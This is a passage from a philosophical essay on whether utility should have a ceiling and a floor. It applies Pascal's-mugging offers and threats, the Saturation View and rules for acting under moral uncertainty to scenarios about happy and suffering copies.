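Risky gives Alice an average wellbeing of 13, compared with 10 for Safe. Even if she is cautious and applies the same formula to her own wellbeing, Risky gives her an expected utility of 0.52, compared with 0.50 for Safe. The others fare equally well either way. But for the world as a whole, Safe has an expected utility of about 0.70 and Risky only 0.65, because if the coin lands heads, the others' wellbeing already brings utility most of the way to the ceiling. The agent therefore chooses Safe, even though it is worse for Alice and no better for anyone else.

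Kosonen proves that, whatever Alice's attitude to risk, this kind of conflict must arise somewhere if the utility of the world has both an upper and a lower limit. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi helps to explain why. Suppose each person's good and the good of the world both follow expected utility theory, and whatever is better for some and worse for nobody is better overall. Then the utility of the world must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. If the weights are equal and there is no limit on the number of happy people, this sum has no ceiling.

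An agent who wants a ceiling must therefore sometimes overrule the people affected. Kosonen notes that ignoring small probabilities leads to the same kind of conflict, so the conflict is no reason to ignore them instead of adopting a ceiling. MacAskill has already accepted that a more varied world can be better even though it is better for no one. Ben can say something similar, because he thinks two copies provide nearly all the good that any number could. Anna would find this harder to say, because she thinks every copy adds as much good as the last and avoids gambles only because she hates to end up with nothing. If Alice and the others were all copies of Anna, Anna would choose Safe out of caution, although none of them would gain from it and one would lose.

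The stranger's own offer doesn't raise this conflict, because refusing it is better for the person who would have to kneel.

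## Whether the badness of suffering copies also levels off

A stranger who can't tempt an agent by offering to create happy copies of it can instead threaten to create suffering ones. Yudkowsky's original mugger made a threat, and a ceiling on utility doesn't protect against threats, because it limits only how much an agent can gain. To limit how much the agent can lose, its utility would also need a floor, a level it never falls below however much suffering there is.

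Suppose an agent has the high ceiling of 10^36 but no floor, and each tortured copy has a utility of −1. If the stranger has a probability of 10^-42 of keeping his word, the agent refuses to kneel for any number of satisfied copies, though only just. He then threatens to torture 10^37 copies unless it kneels. Refusing now has an expected disutility of 10^-42 × 10^37 = 10^-5, ten times that of kneeling, so the agent kneels. Had he threatened 3^^^^3 copies, it would have knelt even at odds of one in a googolplex. Lowering the ceiling would not change either result.

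### The devil's deals in reverse

Beckstead and Thomas define recklessness and timidity for bad payoffs as well as good ones. We can illustrate both by reversing the devil's deals. You begin with less than one chance in 10^21 of suffering 10^50,000 years of torture. The devil offers to divide the years by ten if you let him raise the probability by about a tenth of a per cent, and he repeats the offer 50,000 times. Each exchange seems to improve your prospects enormously, but accepting them all makes a year of torture certain.

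A negatively reckless person would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a chance, however small, of enough additional years of suffering. A negatively timid person sometimes refuses to swap one risk of suffering for another that involves far less suffering but is very slightly more likely. Someone who maximises expected utility is negatively timid if their utility has a lower bound and negatively reckless if it doesn't.

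Keeping the tiny chance of torture seems sensible here, which supports a floor. But Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of floors, because additional years of bad life don't seem to become less bad. They also think their arguments against timidity are especially strong against the negative kind, partly because negative timidity leads people to seek out terrible risks.

Suppose T years of torture have a disutility of T/(T + 1,000). A thousand years for certain then have a disutility of 1/2, while an even chance of 3^^^^3 years has a disutility of just under 1/2, so someone with this utility function would prefer the even chance. They would also prefer a 99.9 per cent chance of 3^^^^3 years of torture to a million years for certain. If we replace the 1,000 with 10^36, they would still prefer the even chance, but only when the certain torture lasts at least 10^36 years.

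Ignoring probabilities below some threshold is no better. A risk just below the threshold that 10^80 people will be tortured would be no worse than a very slightly higher risk that one person will be. Beckstead and Thomas consider this view untenable.

### Good lives with a limit, bad lives without one

Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, considers theories on which additional good lives add less and less value, up to some limit. He objects that we can't plausibly say the same about lives full of suffering, since the badness of more such suffering would never decline. He also thinks we can't plausibly restrict these theories to good lives, which counts against capping the value of happy copies while letting the badness of suffering copies add up without limit. The view he prefers puts no upper limit on the combined value of good lives, so it doesn't support a cap either.

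The stranger's offer shows one difficulty with treating good and bad lives differently. Suppose he is honest, but one copy in every 10 quadrillion malfunctions and suffers terribly. With the high ceiling and no floor, the happy copies can never be worth more than 10^36, while the suffering grows in proportion to the number of copies. Beyond about 10^52 copies, the suffering outweighs all the happiness. The stranger promises far more copies than that, so an agent that expected this failure rate should pay him not to keep his promise, even though almost all the copies would have everything they want. Even a one-in-a-googol chance of such malfunctions would be enough to justify paying him.

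### MacAskill's three options

Forethought's draft describes three ways of extending the Saturation View to suffering. The first has no lower limit on value, so suffering counts as it does on the total view. The second has a lower limit as far below zero as the upper limit is above it. The third has a lower limit that is further below zero than the second's.

MacAskill finds that without a floor on the badness of suffering, preventing the worst outcomes would take priority over almost everything else, even if they were extremely unlikely. Fanaticism about suffering would also return. For example, a billion galaxies of suffering for certain could be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss with a one-in-Graham's-number chance of also creating enough lives that are barely worse than nothing. He thinks accepting results like this would undermine much of the reason for adopting the Saturation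 View.

The second option protects an agent equally from threats and offers. With the high ceiling and a matching floor, the agent would kneel to prevent the torture of 3^^^^3 copies only if the chance of preventing it exceeded 10^-42. But each additional amount of suffering is then less bad than the last, which leads to what MacAskill calls the "cheap suffering" problem.

The nine-cell grid illustrates the problem. A life with a wellbeing of −4 in a corner cell adds 1 to the negative intensity of four cells, so N copies of it lower the value of the world by 4N/(N + 1). The first copy lowers it by 2 and the hundredth by about 0.0004. Once there are 5,000 copies, even 3^^^^3 more would lower it by less than 0.0008. If there are no good lives, adding one with a wellbeing of 0.001 to the middle cell raises the value by just under 0.001. It would therefore be better to create 3^^^^3 more lives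 of torment together with that one barely good life than to do nothing.

MacAskill finds it natural to think that the worst possible world is further below zero than the best is above it, as on the third option. Some large and varied enough population of suffering lives would then outweigh any population of good lives. He isn't sure whether this is a problem or an advantage. However, an agent with a lower floor is easier to threaten. With a ceiling of 10^36 and a floor of −10^40, an agent whose credence in the stranger is 2^-140 refuses every promise but kneels if the threat is large enough, because the expected loss is then about 7,000 times the disutility of kneeling.

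He suggests that we could make it very rare for further suffering to count for little by giving the theory an extremely deep floor and letting badness add up almost linearly until there are astronomical numbers of near-copies. But such a floor does little to protect an agent from threats. Suppose that N tortured copies have a utility of −DN/(N + D), which stays above a floor of −D. If the agent gives the stranger one chance in 10 quadrillion, as Bostrom's Pascal did, it can refuse every threat only if D is no more than about 10^10. But with that D, once 10^13 copies are suffering, torturing one more is only about as bad as kneeling. If D is 10^36, further suffering counts for this little only after about 10^39 copies, but the agent gives in to large threats at any probability above 10^-42.

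### Why another kind of floor would not help

Anna might reply that additional suffering counts for too little only on views where the badness of suffering itself levels off. She could hold that each tortured copy is exactly as bad as the last, and put a floor only on the utility function she uses to choose between gambles. MacAskill argues that any view with a floor has a similar problem if it requires maximising an expected value.

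In his example, you think it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty and that it already contains an enormous amount of suffering. You can do nothing or choose an act that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it isn't. Suppose D is 10^36, the barely good life has a utility of 10^-6, and the second universe already contains 10^46 suffering lives. Adding a trillion more lowers utility by only about 10^-8. You should therefore choose the act, although it is as likely to create a trillion suffering lives as one barely good life.

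Anna could avoid this result by applying the floor only to the suffering her own choice adds. The trillion lives would then count almost in full, whatever else the universe contained. But if she were choosing between two acts that would each create at least 10^46 suffering lives, she would still treat a further trillion as almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas point out separate objections to judging acts only by the difference they make.

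MacAskill concludes that we must give up expected value maximisation, accept fanaticism, or accept that further suffering adds little badness once enough similar suffering exists. He considers his view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it, though he sees no alternative that avoids implausible results. In the EA Forum discussion of Forethought's draft, Häberli stressed that torture is just as bad for the victim even if others have suffered something similar. He added that we could probably never find out whether distant aliens had had such experiences, though the answer might radically change how much our actions matter.

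The problem isn't rare if the universe is infinite and already contains infinitely many experiences of every kind. In the simplest version of the Saturation View, one more torture would then make the world no worse. MacAskill leans towards a version that uses infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. In that version, one more torture would still make the world infinitesimally worse.

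A reader of Forethought's follow-up saw a more immediate implication, which is that if suffering saturates, the suffering of farmed animals may matter less than people assume, since so many of them have such similar lives. The size of this effect depends on the floor. With D at 10^36, even the trillionth animal's suffering would count for almost exactly as much as the first's, but with D at 10^10 it would count for only about a ten-thousandth as much.

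### Diverse Hell and Uniform Hell

If variety makes good lives more valuable, it might also make bad lives worse. MacAskill imagines two hells with the same enormous population. In Diverse Hell, Satan tortures each person in a different way, and some suffer slightly more than others. In Uniform Hell, everyone is a perfect copy of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. Uniform Hell therefore contains more total suffering, but MacAskill is inclined to think that Diverse Hell is worse.

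He is less sure of this than of the corresponding judgement about good lives. Dante's *Inferno* and traditional Buddhist, Greek and Islamic depictions of hell mostly describe many different torments, but this is partly because each punishment is meant to fit a particular sin. The endless repetition of rolling a boulder up a hill is part of what makes Sisyphus's punishment frightening. In Forethought's follow-up, he says his intuitions are mixed and that he has only a weak intuition that varied tortures are worse.

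If we treat good and bad lives symmetrically, the nine-cell grid gives a disturbing result. Eight lives, one of each outer type and each with a wellbeing of −6, have a total value of about −7.45. Suppose Satan turns them all into copies of one life from the top edge, each with a wellbeing of −7. Everyone now suffers more, but the value of the world rises to about −5.42.

JKM, who also offered the polar bear example, applied MacAskill's argument for variety to pain, comparing endless repetition of a terrible torture with alternation between that torture and a slightly worse one. JKM would choose the repetition, simply because it involves less suffering. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks variety is always valuable, but MacAskill could make the same choice, because the alternation contains more suffering and a greater variety of it.

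A better test is to compare repeating the worse of two tortures with alternating between them. If variety in itself makes pain worse, the repetition might be better even though it hurts more, but it is hard to imagine anyone choosing it for themselves. MacAskill's argument from a single life therefore gives little support to the idea that varied suffering is worse, even if we would want variety among our joys.

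MacAskill has another version of the theory, with many types of good experience but only one type of bad experience. Diverse Hell and Uniform Hell then differ only in how much people suffer, so Uniform Hell is slightly worse. But if there is still a limit to how bad suffering can be in total, all suffering now counts towards that one limit. An entirely new form of torture would add little badness once there was enough suffering of any other kind. He could also no longer say that distant lives affect the value of ours only if they are similar, since the pain of utterly alien minds would make human pain count for less.

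*The Reified Referent*, an online reply to MacAskill, argues that a difference between worlds matters only if some being feels it. It imagines two beings in sealed rooms who never learn of each other. In one world, the first has a foot massage and the second a wonderful meal. In the other, both have the meal, which is exactly as good as the massage. Neither being is better off in either world, so the author concludes that the varied world is no better. This conclusion is even harder to reject if the two experiences are equally painful tortures instead.

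The author also worries that valuing variety could encourage lives that swing between extremes and so increase the risk of severe suffering. On the Saturation View, a wider range of wellbeing doesn't by itself count as variety. But the worry is partly justified if the badness of suffering levels off. Once the badness of a certain kind of misery has nearly reached its limit, more of that misery would make things only slightly worse, and new kinds of joy could outweigh it.

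### Whether the reasons for a ceiling apply to pain

Additional copies of a good life soon add little as insurance against losing it. This reason for leveling off doesn't apply to pain, because nobody wants suffering to continue in a backup copy, and one person's freedom from pain is no substitute for another's.

Suppose that each of the hundred simulations in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* contains a copy of you in agony. Plan A is certain to free 99 of them and leave one suffering. Plan B has a 99 per cent chance of freeing them all and a 1 per cent chance of freeing none. Suppose also that N suffering copies have a utility of −2N/(N + 1), the mirror image of the low ceiling. Plan A then has an expected utility of −1, so freeing 99 of the 100 copies removes only about half of the badness. Plan B has an expected utility of about −0.02. An agent with this utility function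 would still choose Plan B if its chance of failure were 50 per cent, although an average of fifty copies would then go on suffering instead of one.

The argument from projects applies to part of what makes torture bad. If torture stops you from finishing a book, it may matter little that a second copy also fails to finish the same book. Williams's point about running out of reasons to live doesn't apply to the pain itself, because pain is bad whether or not the sufferer still has any ambitions. A person might become numb after years of torture, but they would then be in less pain, which is no reason to treat the same amount of pain as less bad.

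Pain also has no counterpart to the special value of a first achievement. A torturer who invents a new method of torture may deserve special blame, but the thousandth victim suffers as much as the first.

One reason for levelling off also applies to suffering. If you value your future by averaging over your later selves, and your own life counts as 0 and a tortured copy's as −2, the average is −1 with one copy and never reaches −2 however many are added. You might then fear the torture of 3^^^^3 copies less than twice as much as the torture of one. But this covers only your fear for yourself, and the copies' suffering is also bad for them, which is a reason to prevent it even if you would never be one of them.

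A reader of *The Reified Referent* questions whether the number of copies matters even to the copies themselves. If two experiences are exactly alike, someone having one of them can't tell which of the two it is, so adding the second doesn't seem to benefit anyone. By the same reasoning, torturing an exact copy wouldn't seem to harm anyone. Bostrom found this implication about copied pain far-fetched.

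Someone may think that the value of happy copies has a ceiling but the badness of suffering copies has no limit. They can still resist ever larger threats by assigning them probabilities that fall in proportion to the number of copies, as the leverage penalty does. But this penalty works equally well against promises, so an agent who uses it to refuse threats no longer needs a ceiling to refuse the stranger's offer.

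## Refusing the offer while unsure of one's own values

The LessWrong commenter hedged the refusal, saying that their utility function did not reach the necessary extremes "as far as I know". Most people who accept a ceiling on their utility would have to hedge similarly, because it is hard to be certain that the ten-billionth satisfied copy adds almost nothing.

Suppose an agent is 99.9 per cent confident in the low ceiling, on which no number of copies is worth as much as 2, and gives the remaining 0.1 per cent to the view that copies count linearly. The first copy is worth about 1 on both views, kneeling loses one millionth, and the stranger has a chance of 10^-42 of delivering. On the low ceiling alone, the agent would refuse any promise at these odds. But if it averages the two views, the linear one adds

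0.001 × 10^-42 × N = 10^-45 × N

to the expected gain from N copies. This exceeds one millionth once N passes 10^39, so the agent kneels because of a view it thinks is almost certainly false.

Being more confident that the linear view is false helps the agent very little. If the agent's credence in that view is one in a googol, the stranger has to promise 10^136 copies. If it is one in a googolplex, promising a number of copies equal to a tower of five threes (3^3^3^3^3) is still more than enough.

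Doubt about the height of the ceiling can have a similar effect. An agent that gives 0.1 per cent credence to the high ceiling of 10^36, and the rest to the low one, has an average ceiling of about 10^33. It accepts a large enough offer at any odds better than 10^-39. Suppose instead that an agent gives a credence of 1/2 to a ceiling of 2, 1/4 to a ceiling of 4, 1/8 to a ceiling of 8, and so on. Each of these infinitely many possibilities can contribute as much as 1 to the average value of the offer, so that average grows without limit, roughly like the logarithm of N. A stranger who promises a large enough N can still tempt this agent, even though it is certain that there is a ceiling.

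### How recklessness spreads

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem with the linear view is a general one. They make three assumptions:

1. Each view in which the agent has some credence ranks gambles by expected utility, using its own utility function.
2. The agent's own preferences also maximise the expected value of some utility function.
3. If every view says that A is at least as good as B, the agent does not prefer B. If one of the views also says that A is better, the agent prefers A.

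Harsanyi's theorem, which earlier connected the good of individuals to the good of the world, applies here with views in place of people. It implies that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the views' utility functions,

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

where every weight α is greater than zero. If u₁ has no ceiling, multiplying it by a tiny positive number doesn't give it one, so u has no ceiling either. An agent with any credence at all in a reckless view must therefore be reckless.

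The calculation with 10^39 copies assumed more than this by putting both views on a common scale, where the first copy is worth 1, and using the agent's credences as the weights. Beckstead and Thomas point out that their argument needs no account of how to compare the scales of different views. The comparison affects only the sizes of the weights, and so how many copies the stranger has to promise.

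There are exceptions, because extreme views can cancel out. Suppose the agent also has a credence of 0.002 in the view that each copy makes the world worse by as much as the linear view says the copy makes it better. The average then falls without limit as copies are added, and the agent should pay the stranger not to use his powers. Beckstead and Thomas set such cases aside by assuming all views count larger payoffs as better.

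This kind of influence can arise without absurd odds. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord consider a generation that could give up 0.1 per cent of its wellbeing to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. They suppose that humanity would otherwise last a million years, with seven billion people in each century. The total view then favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a view that counts only existing people opposes it. Anyone who averages the two views should therefore make the sacrifice if their credence in the total view is more than about one per cent of their credence in the other.

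Greaves and Ord find that, in large enough populations, the total view also overpowers Hurka's formula, which was meant to behave like the total view only in small ones. They have some sympathy with readers who would give up averaging because of such results.

Averaging may also fail to give any answer. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, notes that it is natural to interpret an absolute moral prohibition as making the forbidden act infinitely bad. Baker's example is murder, but the same interpretation could apply to idolatry, and the stranger is asking for worship. An agent with some credence in an absolute ban on idolatry, and some in the view that infinitely many copies would be infinitely good, could face both an infinite expected loss and an infinite expected gain from the same act, which would leave the average undefined.

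### Other scales

An agent who averages two views has to decide how much a unit of value on one is worth on the other. Greaves and Ord illustrate this with a population of four people at a wellbeing of 50 and another of sixteen people at 25. The total view puts the larger population 200 units ahead, and the average view puts it 25 units behind. An agent who gives the two views equal credence therefore favors the larger population. But nothing in the average view fixes the size of its units, and multiplying all its values by a million reverses the result.

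In the stranger's case, we can naturally line up the scales at the first copy, because the linear view and the low ceiling give it the same value relative to sixteen minutes of good life. They differ only in how they value later copies. We could choose another exchange rate, but no fixed rate protects the agent, because the stranger can always promise more copies. If each unit on the linear view counted for only 10^-50 of a unit on the other, the stranger would have to promise 10^89 copies instead of 10^39.

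To stop him, the rate would have to change with the size of his promise. One proposal rescales the views in each choice so that the best and worst available options are equally far apart on every view. When the only options are kneeling and refusing, the agent then always follows the more credible view and refuses.

Baker objects that such methods ignore how much is at stake. Suppose an agent is 51 per cent confident in the low ceiling and 49 per cent confident in the linear view. It can have two copies for certain, or toss a coin for a trillion. If the low ceiling is right, the two copies are better by about a third of one copy. If the linear view is right, the toss is better by almost half a trillion copies. With rescaling, the agent takes the two copies because it is two points more confident in the low ceiling, which seems a poor way to respond to that much uncertainty.

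Rescaling also makes the agent's ranking of two options depend on which other options are available. The agent therefore no longer maximises a single utility function, which is how it avoids Beckstead and Thomas's conclusion.

### Other rules for combining views

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, keep the common scale but replace the average. They call a rule fanatical if views with little credence can determine how it ranks options, regardless of the other views.

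In their example, a firefighting robot has time to enter only one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is an even chance that four people are in the left-hand one. The robot has 99 per cent confidence in a utilitarian view on which entering the left room scores −1 and entering the right scores −2, and 1 per cent in a duty-based view on which the scores are −10,000 and −1,000. Weighted by confidence, the averages are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot enters the right room because of a view in which it has only 1 per cent confidence.

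Szabo and colleagues prove the following about three rules:

| Rule | How much credence a group of views needs to dictate the ranking |
|---|---|
| Average, or expected choiceworthiness | Any amount above zero, if its stakes are high enough |
| Trimmed mean | More than the share of credence trimmed at each end |
| Median | At least half |

The trimmed mean leaves out the views that give an option its highest and lowest scores, up to a fixed share of credence at each end. If that share is 1 per cent, an agent with a 0.1 per cent credence in the linear view leaves that view out when scoring the stranger's offer, and refuses. But if its credence in the linear view rises to 1.1 per cent, the view stays in, and the stranger can again get the agent to accept by promising more copies. Ignoring small probabilities had the same weakness for probabilities just above the threshold.

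The median avoids this, but Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that it lets a view with more than half the credence override all the others, however high their stakes. It can even give no weight to a view that no other view opposes. Suppose you are 60 per cent confident that a copy of you would have no value and 40 per cent confident that its life would be as valuable as yours. Someone offers to create one, with no downside for anyone. The copy's median value is zero, so the median implies that you should be indifferent, even though you have a substantial reason to accept and no reason to refuse.

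Another rule is to follow whichever view you find most credible. Greaves and Ord object that the result depends on how you divide up the views. Suppose you give 40 per cent of your credence to the linear view and 20 per cent each to ceilings of 2, 200 and 20,000. The linear view has the most credence, so you accept the offer. But if you count the three ceilings as versions of a single view, that view has 60 per cent and you refuse.

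Baker also mentions the moral parliament, in which imaginary delegates represent each view in proportion to its credence, then bargain and vote. A tiny faction can't outvote the rest, but it might be able to trade for their votes. The delegates for the linear view would gladly give up their influence over every ordinary decision in exchange for control over the reply to the stranger. The others might well accept, since kneeling takes only sixteen minutes. A parliament that can make such deals may therefore kneel after all. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* describes a deal of this kind, in which the total utilitarian part of a person's moral uncertainty gives up influence in this universe for influence in universes with far more resources, though it acknowledges that a total utilitarian may not accept the reasoning.

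Some philosophers think we may disregard whatever we know to be false, even if our credence in it is above zero. Baker replies that even if we know that the mugger is a fraud, we don't know that every high-stakes moral view is false. I think this is right, but if we may disregard the possibility that the mugger is honest, we can still refuse him no matter how much copies are worth.

### Whether there is anything to be unsure about

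The commenter could reply more simply that a utility function only records which gambles an agent prefers. On this view, if the commenter, after thinking it over, would refuse to kneel at odds of 10^-42 no matter how many copies were offered, then their utility function has a ceiling. There is no further fact about the utility of copies that they might have got wrong. "As far as I know" would then express only uncertainty about what they would choose, which they could reduce by imagining more gambles.

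This works for someone who is reporting a preference, but not for Ben, who refuses because he believes that two copies provide nearly all the good that any number could. If value is a matter of fact, that belief may be false. Baker quotes the philosopher Bradley Monton, who imagines a choice that would benefit more and more orphans, and insists that each added orphan's wellbeing matters as much as the others'. If Monton is right, Ben's preferences don't make the later copies' happiness any less good, and by refusing he gives up a chance of something far better than he supposes.

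Ben might reply that there are no facts about how much better one outcome is than another. Beckstead and Thomas note that some philosophers, including John Broome, think the question "how much better?" is ambiguous at best, and that we can make it precise by asking which gambles are better. But Ben can also be unsure which gambles are better. If there is a fact about whether a tiny chance of 10^40 copies is better than sixteen minutes of good life, he may be wrong about it, so he can have the same doubt without asking how much better one outcome is than another.

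Anna's ceiling, by contrast, comes from her caution, and she can apply it to each view's scores before averaging them. Baker discusses a proposal like this. An agent is 99.999 per cent confident in a moderate view on which one act scores 10 and another 5. The remaining 0.001 per cent goes to an extreme view on which they score 5 and 1,000,000. The averages are about 10 and 15, so the agent follows the extreme view. If the agent first converts the scores into utilities that level off at 100, the averages become about 9.97 and 5, and the agent follows the moderate view.

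Baker objects that the agent should also be unsure whether so much caution is appropriate. If Anna gives some credence to the rule of averaging the scores as they stand, she has to weigh it against her own rule, and the averaging rule implies that far more is at stake. She therefore faces the same problem again, this time about which rule to follow. She could insist that people should follow the correct decision theory, whatever doubts they have about it, and Baker leaves this open. Greaves and Ord call the corresponding advice about theories of value "singularly unhelpful" to people who don't know which theory is correct.

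### Adopting a ceiling for protection

An agent that can't rule out the linear view could perhaps still give itself a ceiling to avoid being exploited. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, raise a similar possibility for an artificial general intelligence that can rewrite its own utility function. In their example, a machine cares only about the number of paperclips, and someone threatens to eradicate paperclips throughout an infinite universe. The machine might give in even if it thought there was only a 10^-12 chance that the threat was real, so it might want to change its utility function until giving in no longer maximised utility. They argue that it should do this only if it expects to do better by its current utility function, which usually requires other agents to be able to observe the change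 and treat the machine differently because of it.

A visible change of this kind could benefit an agent by discouraging threats, but that gives it no reason to protect itself from offers. To an agent that values copies linearly, a 10^-42 chance of getting 10^50 copies is worth a hundred million copies, so the stranger's terms would seem excellent. If the agent adopted a ceiling on the value of copies, it would turn such offers down, and strangers who could see the ceiling would stop making them. By the agent's current utility function, that would be a disaster. An agent that is nearly sure there is a ceiling, but averages in a small credence in the linear view, would reject the change for the same reason.

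People can't easily rewrite their preferences, but they can resolve never to accept such offers from strangers. Whether they may do so depends partly on what rationality requires. Tarsney defines fanaticism as the view that rationality requires reckless preferences, and anti-fanaticism as the view that it requires you to turn down some long shots, however large the prize. If neither is true, rationality permits both kinds of preference, and someone whose utility is already bounded can keep it that way without proving that the linear view is false.

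For someone who thinks the value of the copies is a matter of fact, this permission isn't enough. Resolving to refuse would protect them from wasting time on a liar. But if each copy's happiness really does add as much good as the last, the resolution would also make them refuse an offer they ought to accept by the standard they are trying to follow.
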